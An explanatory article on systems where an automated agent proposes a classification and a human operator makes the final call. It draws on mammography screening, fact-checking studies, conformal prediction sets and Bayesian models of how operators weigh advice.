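# When a learning agent proposes a classification and a human operator makes the final call

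## The loop and its parts

In many classification jobs, an automated system now suggests a label for each case, and a person who can also see the case makes the decision. Some radiologists in Germany read screening mammograms this way. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes the same arrangement for air defence, in which a trained system ranks incoming drones by threat and human operators approve or change the ranking.

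The agent is the automated system, its proposal is the label it suggests, and the operator is the person who makes the final call. Help is everything the agent shows the operator: a label, a confidence figure, reasons, a marked region on an image, or nothing at all. The ground truth is the correct label, which must come from a source other than the agent or the operator. The arrangement is a loop because the ground truth, or the operator's verdict when it is used instead, can change what the agent does on later cases.

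### One scan through the loop

Germany's breast screening programme covers women aged 50 to 69. Each woman has two X-ray images taken of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 of these women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used a viewer with a built-in AI system, Vara MG.

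The software scores the images in each scan from that group. If they look highly unsuspicious, it puts the tag "normal" beside the scan in the radiologist's worklist. If they look highly suspicious, it adds no mark at first. The radiologist reads the scan without help, and an alert appears only if the radiologist calls it clear. The alert marks the suspicious region on the image and prompts the radiologist to review the decision. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert. Scans between these extremes carry no label.

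If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists reviews the case. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, in some cases a biopsy. The results of those tests are the closest thing to ground truth available in screening.

In the AI-supported group, the software rated 3,959 scans suspicious enough for an alert, and the alert appeared on 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, of which 541 led to a recall and 204 to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists also overruled the software's "normal" tag on 8,032 scans by sending them to a consensus conference, and 20 of these scans led to a cancer diagnosis.

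Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Unless the second radiologist raised a concern, nobody ordered further tests, so nobody learned at the time whether the software had been right. The operator's decision therefore partly determines whether anyone ever learns the correct classification.

The last step is the update. It can happen after every case or in batches, when a developer retrains the system on cases with known outcomes and releases a new version.

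### Reinforcement learning, from the beginning

Reinforcement learning is one way to do the updating. The learner tries something, gets a number back, and gradually shifts toward whatever brings higher numbers, without being shown the right answer. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard account. At each step the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks one of the available options, called the action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either directly or by assigning each action a probability. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over the whole run, which may mean giving up some reward now.

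A Markov decision process describes this set-up mathematically. Its core is one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. Because the function depends only on the present state and action, the designer must include in the state everything from the past that still matters for what comes next.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fitted these terms to an agent that proposes and a person who decides. Their participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. The state held the type of question, the agent's uncertainty, and three facts about the operator: a liking for effortful thought, starting knowledge, and the record so far on that type of question. With four question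 types and two levels for everything else, that makes 64 states. The actions were four kinds of help: nothing, an explanation alone, a proposal with an explanation, or a button that revealed both on request. The reward combined two scores:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p records whether the operator got this question right, d records whether the operator later got a test question right without help, and λ sets their relative weight. An answer counted as right if it matched the human expert's, whether or not it agreed with the agent's.

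The mapping is simpler than a real deployment would be. The researchers represented the agent's uncertainty with a flag for whether its proposal was correct, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because a working agent has only its own estimate. The state also leaves out the operator's tiredness and any memory of the last bad proposal. If those affect the operator's decisions, the Markov assumption holds only approximately.

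It may seem odd, but in this scheme the operator belongs to the environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place everything that the learner cannot change at will outside the learner. A policy can choose what the operator sees. It cannot choose what the operator decides. (Textbooks call the learner "the agent", which invites confusion here, because the software that picks the help need not be the software that produces the proposals.)

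### Two places where learning can enter

Buçinca and colleagues kept the proposals fixed and trained a policy to choose which help to show. The agent can also learn to change its proposals, using the operator's verdict as the reward. A radiologist who rejects an alert would then teach the agent to raise fewer like it.

The two need different rewards, although they look much alike on a diagram because in both a signal runs from the operator back to the machine. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two labels on 100 cases and is right on 80. With help in style A, the operator accepts all 80 right proposals and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. With style B, the operator accepts 78 of the right proposals and 6 of the wrong ones. Style A gets more proposals accepted, 95 to 84, but style B leads to more correct final calls, 92 to 85, because with only two labels, rejecting a wrong proposal gives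 the right answer. A designer who uses the operator's acceptance as the reward for choosing help will therefore train the policy toward style A, and so toward persuading the operator.

Sutton and Barto give the same warning about chess, where a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them while losing the game. The opposite mistake is to treat operators' verdicts as independent marks on the agent's work when the agent's help influenced them, which can feed the agent's errors back into its training. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that people have to specify the states, the actions and the reward before learning can start. So the designer has to choose early on whether to reward acceptance or correctness.

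Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) make a closely related distinction in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* In what they call human-in-the-loop systems, the AI decides and people correct or teach it, as when viewers give feedback to a video recommender that still picks the videos. In AI-in-the-loop systems, a person decides and the AI assists, as when software reminds a physician that a patient about to get steroids for a knee injury has diabetes. Accuracy is a fair measure of the recommender, and the main worry is that people will teach it badly. The physician's software should be judged by what happens to patients, and the worry is how the physician interprets the warning. Natarajan and colleagues argue that designers who confuse the two kinds of system judge theirs by the wrong criteria and may discover the consequences only after deployment. They support this with examples rather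 than an experiment, but the invented numbers above show how easily it could happen.

### Automation, routing and the emergency switch

The phrase "human in the loop" does little to distinguish arrangements. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses it for systems that take no action without a person's approval, which is nearly the reverse of Natarajan's usage. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself, and a person "out of the loop" has at most given the system initial guidance.

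Under full automation, the agent's label is final. Under routing, the agent decides some cases alone, usually those where its confidence is high, and passes the rest to a person. Eisemann and colleagues calculated the effect of routing in the German programme by treating every "normal" tag as final. Radiologists would have skipped 56.7% of the scans. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found in scans tagged "normal" would have been missed at that screening. The calculation uses past data, and radiologists who read only the remaining scans might have read them differently.

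Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish routing, where only one party produces the final judgement on any given case, from the loop, where both judgements are available and someone has to combine them.

An operator who intervenes only in emergencies has a different job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks systems on five levels by the user's role, and at the highest level the user is only an observer. (The paper uses "operator" for the user at the lowest level, who directs most of the work.) The operator in the loop has to decide every case, including the ordinary ones an observer can let pass, and so at least has a reason to look at each one.

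Making the final call does not guarantee that the operator understands much. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how software that gathers and interprets the information can leave the person as a safety checkpoint with little grasp of the situation. The German alert avoids some of this by making the radiologist read the images first.

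### Who was right

Ideally, the agent and operator together are more accurate than either alone. This is called complementarity, a term that *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) traces to research on human-computer interaction. One can check for this by sorting the cases according to whether the proposal and the final call were each right. The counts below come from a knee MRI study, one of seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Radiologists gave their own diagnosis, saw a proposal from a simulated agent, and then made the final call.

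| | Operator's final call right | Operator's final call wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's proposal right** | Correct proposal, correct result: 993 | Under-reliance: 249 |
| **Agent's proposal wrong** | Agent's error caught: 203 | Agent's error stands, in part through over-reliance: 103 |

The agent's score is the top row, 1,242 of 1,548, or 80%. The pair's score is the left column, 1,196, or 77%. The row and column share the top-left cell, so the pair beats the agent exactly when the operators catch more of the agent's errors than they reject of its correct proposals. Here they caught 203 errors and rejected 249 correct proposals. Before seeing any proposal, the radiologists had been right 1,181 times, or 76%. Seeing the proposals made them slightly more accurate, but the agent alone was still more accurate on these images.

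Under-reliance means rejecting a correct proposal and getting the case wrong, which the table shows directly. Over-reliance means following wrong proposals and doing worse on those cases than without help, so measuring it also requires the operator's unaided diagnoses. Of the 103 cases in the bottom-right cell, the radiologist was already wrong in 82 before seeing the agent's proposal. In the other 21, the radiologist started with the right answer and abandoned it. Over all 306 cases with a wrong proposal, radiologists were right 223 times unaided and 203 times after seeing the proposal, and this drop is the over-reliance. Under-reliance caused many more errors in this study. When the proposal appears from the start, there is no record of a first diagnosis, so nobody can separate the 21 cases from the 82.

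### Two lines of research

The older line of research is human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales of autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the argument that later writers return to most. Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fade without use. The operator tends to have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual from someone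 who has had less practice.

Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happens after about half an hour of watching. The operator must judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Automation that removes the easy parts of the work can thus make the hard parts harder. The most reliable systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

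Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies of moving processes, where a late response can be a disaster. A radiologist reading a still image is under less time pressure, but the point about practice applies better to classification. If software took all the plainly normal scans, radiologists would see fewer examples of what normal looks like. Bainbridge also considered computers that only advise, and thought that an operator following advice would react more slowly than one acting on their own plan and would get no practice in thinking the problem through. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley later called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

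The newer line of work uses human judgement as training data. Taylor lists several forms this can take, such as a pilot demonstrating how to fly, or a layperson marking behaviour as good or bad or picking the better of two attempts. ChatGPT made the method famous. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system learns a reward model from human feedback. This model scores outputs in place of the human raters, and training then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score well.

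Human-factors researchers treat the person as someone the machine should support, while researchers in the newer line of work treat the person as a source of data. A radiologist who clicks "reject" on an alert may be both, if the developer stores the response.

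## What the operator is shown

The German mammography software shows the radiologist only a tag, a marked region, or nothing. Other designs show a confidence figure, written reasons, or the raw evidence without a verdict. An agent can also present several candidate labels or argue for two opposite ones, and a designer can give the operator a panel of agents. The designer also has to decide whether this help appears before the operator makes a judgement, afterwards, or only on request.

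A bare label is quick to read but doesn't help the operator tell a good proposal from a bad one. A confidence figure can help if it is calibrated, meaning that labels given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the confidence figures neural networks attach to their labels are often not calibrated. The network rescales its raw outputs to lie between 0 and 1, so they look like probabilities, but the rescaling doesn't tie them to how often the labels are right.

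The operator can check both reasons and evidence, but reasons support the agent's conclusion, while evidence leaves the operator to reach one. A fact-checking study at Google DeepMind shows that this difference can matter a lot.

### Fifty runs and a threshold

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each one, and their majority verdict was the ground truth. The researchers recruited the operators from the public through Prolific, a website for paid study participants.

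The agent was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the proposal, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence. For example, if 33 runs remain and 20 of them end in "accurate", the proposal is "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or 61%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the confidence cannot drop below 50%. The confidence figures were fairly well calibrated.

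On its own, the agent was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In a first wave, 475 people worked without help, and 75.1% of their individual ratings were right. Between five and six people rated each sentence on average, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6% of the sentences (the paper's appendix has 84.7%), still less often than the agent.

The raters did outperform the agent on sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers therefore used routing, in which the agent's verdict stood wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and people decided the other 280 sentences. The agent was right on 60.5% of these and the raters' majority verdict on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Across all 1,918 sentences, this raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers picked 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so a threshold fixed in advance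 might do slightly worse.

### Ten versions of the screen

In the next wave, the researchers tested what to show people on the uncertain sentences. It is hard for an agent to be useful there, because its proposals are wrong about four times in ten and the people it advises are more accurate than it is. The researchers split raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help. The other nine saw a help box above the sentence from the start. The table shows how individual raters did on the 280 sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from the unassisted group was not statistically significant.

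| Help on screen | Agent's verdict right | Agent's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% (no clear change) |
| Search results and selected quotations ("evidence") | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% |
| Evidence with reasons, but no verdict (two groups) | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
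| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasons and verdict | 86% | Worse | 69.8% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasons, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Two opposing write-ups ("debate") | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% (no clear change) |

Showing evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that clearly beat no help overall. When the agent's hidden verdict was right, evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. (The 71.3% is an average over individual ratings and matches the first wave's majority figure only by coincidence.) When the hidden verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, with no sign of harm.

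Showing raters both reasons and a verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the agent was right, the highest of any group. But raters also followed the agent when it was wrong. The paper's averages imply they got only about 45% of those sentences right, against 61.5% without help, which cancelled most of the gain. A verdict with a confidence figure and no reasons also caused over-reliance. The harm from a verdict alone fell just short of statistical significance, so the result is only weak evidence that showing one is safe.

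Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence did better because the quotations may be sound even when the agent draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the quotations can then still reach the right answer.

Raters relied too much on the assistant even though they were told in the tutorial that it made mistakes, and again in the box that its contents could be misleading. In a follow-up, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right, but those who saw reasons and a verdict still did worse than raters without help on the cases the assistant got wrong.

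In the debate condition, raters saw two full write-ups, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help raters even when the agent's main verdict was right. The agent had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, so many may have ignored it. A better version of debate might help.

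### What practice changed

To test how evidence affects the whole system, the researchers collected enough additional ratings with evidence on screen to take majority verdicts. These verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with them reached 91.3% accuracy overall. Routing with unassisted raters reached 89.3%, but those ratings came from an earlier wave. The researchers opened the later wave to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had already practised the task.

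The final wave suggests that practice explains a good part of the gap. Unassisted raters from the same pool now got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Routing with their majority verdicts reached 90.3%, halfway to the figure for evidence. With evidence on screen, routing in this wave reached 90.5%, practically the same. (Fewer people rated each sentence this time, which weakens a majority verdict, so the 90.3% and the 91.3% are not strictly comparable.)

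On the 280 uncertain sentences, showing evidence no longer made a clear difference to practised raters. Showing them the fullest help (evidence, reasons, verdict and confidence) lowered their individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits new operators may therefore hinder them once they have learned the job, and a designer who tests a screen only on newcomers would miss this.

### A short list instead of one label

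When a task has twenty possible labels, rather than the two in fact-checking, the agent can offer the operator a shortlist. The simplest kind has a fixed length, such as the agent's top three labels. A prediction set varies in length, so the operator sees one label when the agent's confidence is high and several when it is low.

Conformal prediction is the usual way to build such sets. The designer first decides how often a set may miss the true label, say one time in ten. The designer then takes past cases with known labels that the agent did not train on and gives each a score, typically 1 minus the probability that the agent assigned to the true label. These scores and the chosen miss rate determine a threshold. For each new case, a program scores every possible label in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold.

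Suppose there are nine past animal photos, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.85 (all numbers invented). With nine cases and an allowed miss rate of one in ten, the threshold is the highest score, 0.85. The set therefore includes every label to which the agent gives a probability of at least 0.15. On a blurred photo, the agent gives fox 0.45, dog 0.30, cat 0.20 and wolf 0.05, so the operator sees fox, dog and cat. On a sharp photo where the agent gives fox 0.96, the operator sees only fox.

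The guarantee holds because, if the new photo comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The set leaves out the true label only when that score is the highest, which happens one time in ten. In general, with n past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest past score, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

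This argument does not depend on how the agent works, but it fails if new cases differ from the old ones. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the sets could contain the correct label 99% of the time on sharp photos and far less often on blurred ones. Hullman and colleagues note that some published work wrongly describes the guarantee as "personalized", as if it applied to the set on the screen.

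A set of possible labels does not show which one is most likely. An operator who sees fox, dog and cat does not learn that the agent rated fox much more likely than the others. This matters most when some mistakes are more harmful than others. A doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely, but the decision depends on how much more likely it is, which a calibrated probability would show.

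People make some use of the length of a set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 450 people. Each person either named objects in oddly angled photos shown for 0.22 seconds, named the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Within each task, a third of the people had no help, a third saw the agent's top three labels, and a third saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right label about equally often.

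Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than top-three lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. When the researchers repeated that task with longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because people did best on single-label sets and there were fewer of them.

However, the agent alone scored 67.2% on the emotion task, and on names it also beat the people it helped. People with help did better than the agent only on the photos. Even there, they tended to do worse than unassisted people on objects the agent recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

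Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a narrower benefit. On easy images, people shown prediction sets did no better than people shown a single label or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. The sets gave some advantage on images unlike those the agent had learned from, especially when the sets were small, but the method's guarantee may not hold for such images.

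### Taking options away

In Cresswell and colleagues' experiments, people could ignore the set and pick any label. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a version in which the operator must choose from the set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people on 1,200 noisy images with 16 possible labels. Except on very easy images, people were more accurate with smaller sets.

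The researchers also tested a version with an "Other" option, which let people choose a label outside the set. Accuracy was consistently lower with this option, even though it allowed people to answer correctly when the set lacked the right label. Presumably people abandoned sets that contained the right label more often than they used the option to escape sets that lacked it.

Under the strict version, an operator whose set lacks the right label is certain to be wrong, even if they would have known the answer without help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a way to choose thresholds that keep this kind of harm below a specified level, and examines the trade-off with accuracy.

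Small sets are easier to choose from but leave out the correct label more often. The threshold that best balances the two depends on the operators, and nobody knows it in advance. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez treat choosing the threshold as a bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward for each pick. The options here are thresholds, and the reward is 1 if the operator classifies the case correctly and 0 otherwise.

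Trying every threshold separately would take a great many cases, so some algorithms rely on an assumption that an operator who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contains it, and that an operator who misses it in a set would also have missed it in any larger one. Then a single answer gives the algorithm a result for at least half of the thresholds it has yet to try in that round. No experiment can confirm the assumption directly, because it concerns answers the operator never gave, but the algorithms that relied on it learned faster on the study's data.

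The same approach can work when the operator makes a series of choices. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a ten-by-ten grid. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile. An agent trained with reinforcement learning scores every possible move, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The player may then choose only among moves that score within a margin, ε, of the best one. At ε = 1 every burning tile is available, and at ε = 0 there is almost no choice left. (The system also gives every move except the best a small random boost. This makes results change gradually with ε, so that a bandit algorithm can find a good value with fewer games.)

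The best margin was about 0.1. With it, players scored about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the agent alone. The score is a penalty for tiles that catch fire, so the first figure means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. The agent was already far better than unassisted players, so most of the improvement over free choice came from ruling out bad moves, and the players' own choices added the 2.3%.

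That counts as complementarity, although the margin is small and the evidence comes from one simple game. The design is attractive because players did not have to work out when to trust the agent. They still made the final call, but could choose only among the moves the system allowed.

### Several advisers

A designer can also show the operator advice from several agents, which may disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five agents. The participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each of 50 cases, they gave a first answer, read each agent's label and reasons, and then decided. Each agent was right on exactly 70% of the cases, but the agents made mistakes on different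 ones.

Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. The size of the panel made no clear difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task.

In the income cases where a panel of three contradicted the participant's first answer, participants deferred far more often to a unanimous panel than to a two-to-one majority. When the panel's answer was right, they switched to it 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% of the time if it was split. When the panel's answer was wrong, they kept their own right answer 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60% of the time if it was split.

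In panels of five, a single dissenter weakened the majority's influence on the reoffending and dating tasks. Advice with one dissenter still improved accuracy on all three tasks, but advice that split three to two did not improve it on any. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion, which may be why the larger panels did no better. In a second experiment, with 88 more people, giving the agents faces, names and a conversational tone made no difference to accuracy.

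Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, since the agents were more accurate when they agreed, and this makes it hard to tell good judgement from conformity. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using cases in which agreement did not predict accuracy. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. A language model made three assessments of each car, one from the photographs, one from the technical specifications, and one from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

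Participants still took agreement between the separate verdicts as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed on a car, participants who saw them followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for those who did not. They also overrode wrong advice less often, 25.0% of the time compared with 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Participants overrode wrong advice 46.7% of the time with the separate verdicts on screen and 46.2% without them.

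Across all cars, the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Even the group with the most help, which also read written reasons, was right only 66.9% of the time, below the agent's 75%. In a real system, conflict between data types might well predict errors, but these participants received no feedback that could have shown them whether it did. Three outputs from the same model can also share the same mistake, and people who see them agree may count them as independent opinions. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

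### Before, after or on request

The DeepMind raters saw the agent's help while they were forming a view. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the agent's help. The German mammography software does both, showing its "normal" tag early and its alert late.

Operators who give their own answer before seeing the agent's proposal may notice things the agent missed. Researchers have also tried this order as a way to reduce over-reliance. It also records the operator's unaided judgement. The DeepMind researchers had no such record for individual raters, so they had to compare groups. But the operator has to decide twice, and Tsuchiya and Baba note from earlier research that people tend to give their own estimates too much weight and other people's advice too little. Asking for a commitment first might make that worse.

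There is more reason to let people judge first when their labels will become training data. Duolingo, the language-learning company, wanted to label short sentences by what they imply about the speaker. "My wife is smart", for example, implies an adult. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's annotators judged the sentences independently, before anyone considered a language model's labels. The team was concerned that the model's suggestions would shift the annotators' judgements and so change the mix of labels in the finished data.

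The model still helped choose which sentences people should recheck. Gao and colleagues ran it on sentences that already had labels from an earlier, less careful round. They then sent a sample for relabelling, with about two sentences where the model disagreed with the existing label for every one where it agreed. Afterwards, a senior expert reviewed some cases where the new annotator and the model differed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team did not test the opposite order, so they offer a good argument for having people label first but did not measure how much it helps.

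When help is given only on request, as with the button in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the operator decides when to see it. Operators who already know the answer can skip the advice, but an operator who is confidently wrong has little reason to press the button. The German alert is meant for that situation and appears without a request.

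## How the operator weighs a proposal

When the agent proposes a classification, the operator has to decide how much it should change their mind. They can calculate this exactly using probability theory if they know how sure they are, how often the agent is right, and whether they and the agent tend to make the same mistakes.

### What an ideal operator would do

Odds are the easiest way to combine the operator's own judgment with the agent's proposal. In an invented example, an operator is 70% sure that an incoming drone is a threat, or odds of 70 to 30, which is 2.33 to 1. The agent labels 80% of threats and 80% of harmless drones correctly, and it labels this one harmless. It gives that label to 80% of harmless drones but only 20% of threats, so the label is four times as likely if the drone is harmless. If the agent's errors are independent of the operator's, the operator should divide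 the odds by four. That leaves odds of 0.58 to 1, or a probability of about 37% that the drone is a threat, so the operator should switch to calling it harmless.

An operator who starts 85% sure that the drone is a threat holds odds of 5.67 to 1. If the agent, which is 80% accurate, disagrees, dividing those odds by four leaves 1.42 to 1, or about 59%. The operator should still call the drone a threat, but with much less confidence. An operator who starts less than 80% sure should accept the agent's answer instead. This threshold equals the agent's accuracy, and it changes if one mistake is worse than the other, since a 37% chance of a real attack may be enough to act on.

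### When both make the same mistakes

Dividing by four assumes that the proposal adds new evidence, which it may not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A physician and an agent each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if the physician's errors are independent of the agent's.

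But suppose both read the same X-ray, and the shadows that mislead the physician also mislead the agent half the time. If the agent still catches 70% of the true cases that the physician catches, a patient flagged by both now has only about a 9% chance of being a true case. If the agent flagged exactly the same patients as the physician, its flag would add no information.

Counting shared evidence twice is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model an operator who does this, and find that the effect of showing the proposal depends on how much of the agent's evidence the operator already has. With little overlap, the operator still gains from seeing the proposal. With moderate overlap, a strong enough agent still helps, but a weak one makes the operator less accurate because the double counting hurts accuracy more than the small amount of new information improves it. With high overlap,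 showing the proposal is never best, and either the operator or the agent should decide alone.

People and machines seem to make different mistakes, at least when labelling photographs. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition networks label 4,800 noisy pictures. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. An operator can therefore gain more from a machine's second opinion than from that of an equally accurate colleague.

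In radiology the overlap is larger, and radiologists don't seem to allow for it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, 68 of whom judged the same chest X-rays both with and without an agent's predictions. The researchers fitted a version of the odds rule that lets each source count for too much or too little. In logarithms, multiplying the odds becomes adding:

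log(final odds) = w₁ × log(own odds) + w₂ × log(agent's factor)

The agent's factor is the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds. In the drone example, it was one quarter. An ideal operator has both weights equal to 1. The radiologists' weights were 0.88 on their own judgement and 0.26 on the agent's prediction. With those weights, the operator who began 70% sure of a threat would end about 60% sure and would not switch.

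In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the agent's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. This mistake is more dangerous than giving the agent too little weight, because it can move an estimate in the wrong direction rather than just not far enough in the right one. When the agent put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while an ideal reader with the same information would have lowered them. A prediction of 30% looks like evidence for a rare condition, but it may be lower than one would expect from the radiologist's own reading of the image.

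### When checking costs effort

The model of the ideal operator above ignores the effort of thinking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) takes that effort into account, and shows that a perfectly rational operator will then accept some proposals that are less reliable than their own judgement.

The operator can either accept the proposal or work the case out alone. Let A be the agent's chance of being right and O the operator's. A right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l, and working the case out costs c in effort. The two options are then worth:

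- Accept: A × g − (1 − A) × l
- Work it out: O × g − (1 − O) × l − c

Accepting is at least as good when

A ≥ O − c / (g + l)

The stakes, g + l, are the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator would be right 85% of the time and the agent 78%, that the stakes are 1, and that the effort of judging a case lowers the operator's payoff by 0.1. The threshold for accepting the agent's proposal is then 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. The agent's accuracy is above this threshold, so the operator accepts, and accuracy is seven percentage points lower than if the operator had judged the case. Better information about the agent would not help, because this operator already knows that the agent is less accurate.

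An employer could remedy this by paying a bonus for cases that the operator works out alone and gets right. A bonus of c/O, about 0.12 here, cancels the distortion exactly. But a bonus of 0.2 would raise the threshold to 0.92, and the operator would reject proposals from an agent that is right 90% of the time. To set the bonus correctly, the employer would have to know how much effort each case takes and how good the operator is at it.

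Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photos, choosing from 16 labels. They saw the agent's label and a rough confidence level, then either accepted the label or picked one themselves. The researchers chose ten photos that people and the agent found about equally hard, ten that were easier for the agent and ten that were easier for people. In every group, participants could earn at most £1.80 in bonuses and rewards.

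| Pay for a correct answer | Proposals accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p, whether accepted or worked out | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p if worked out | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p if worked out and the agent's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

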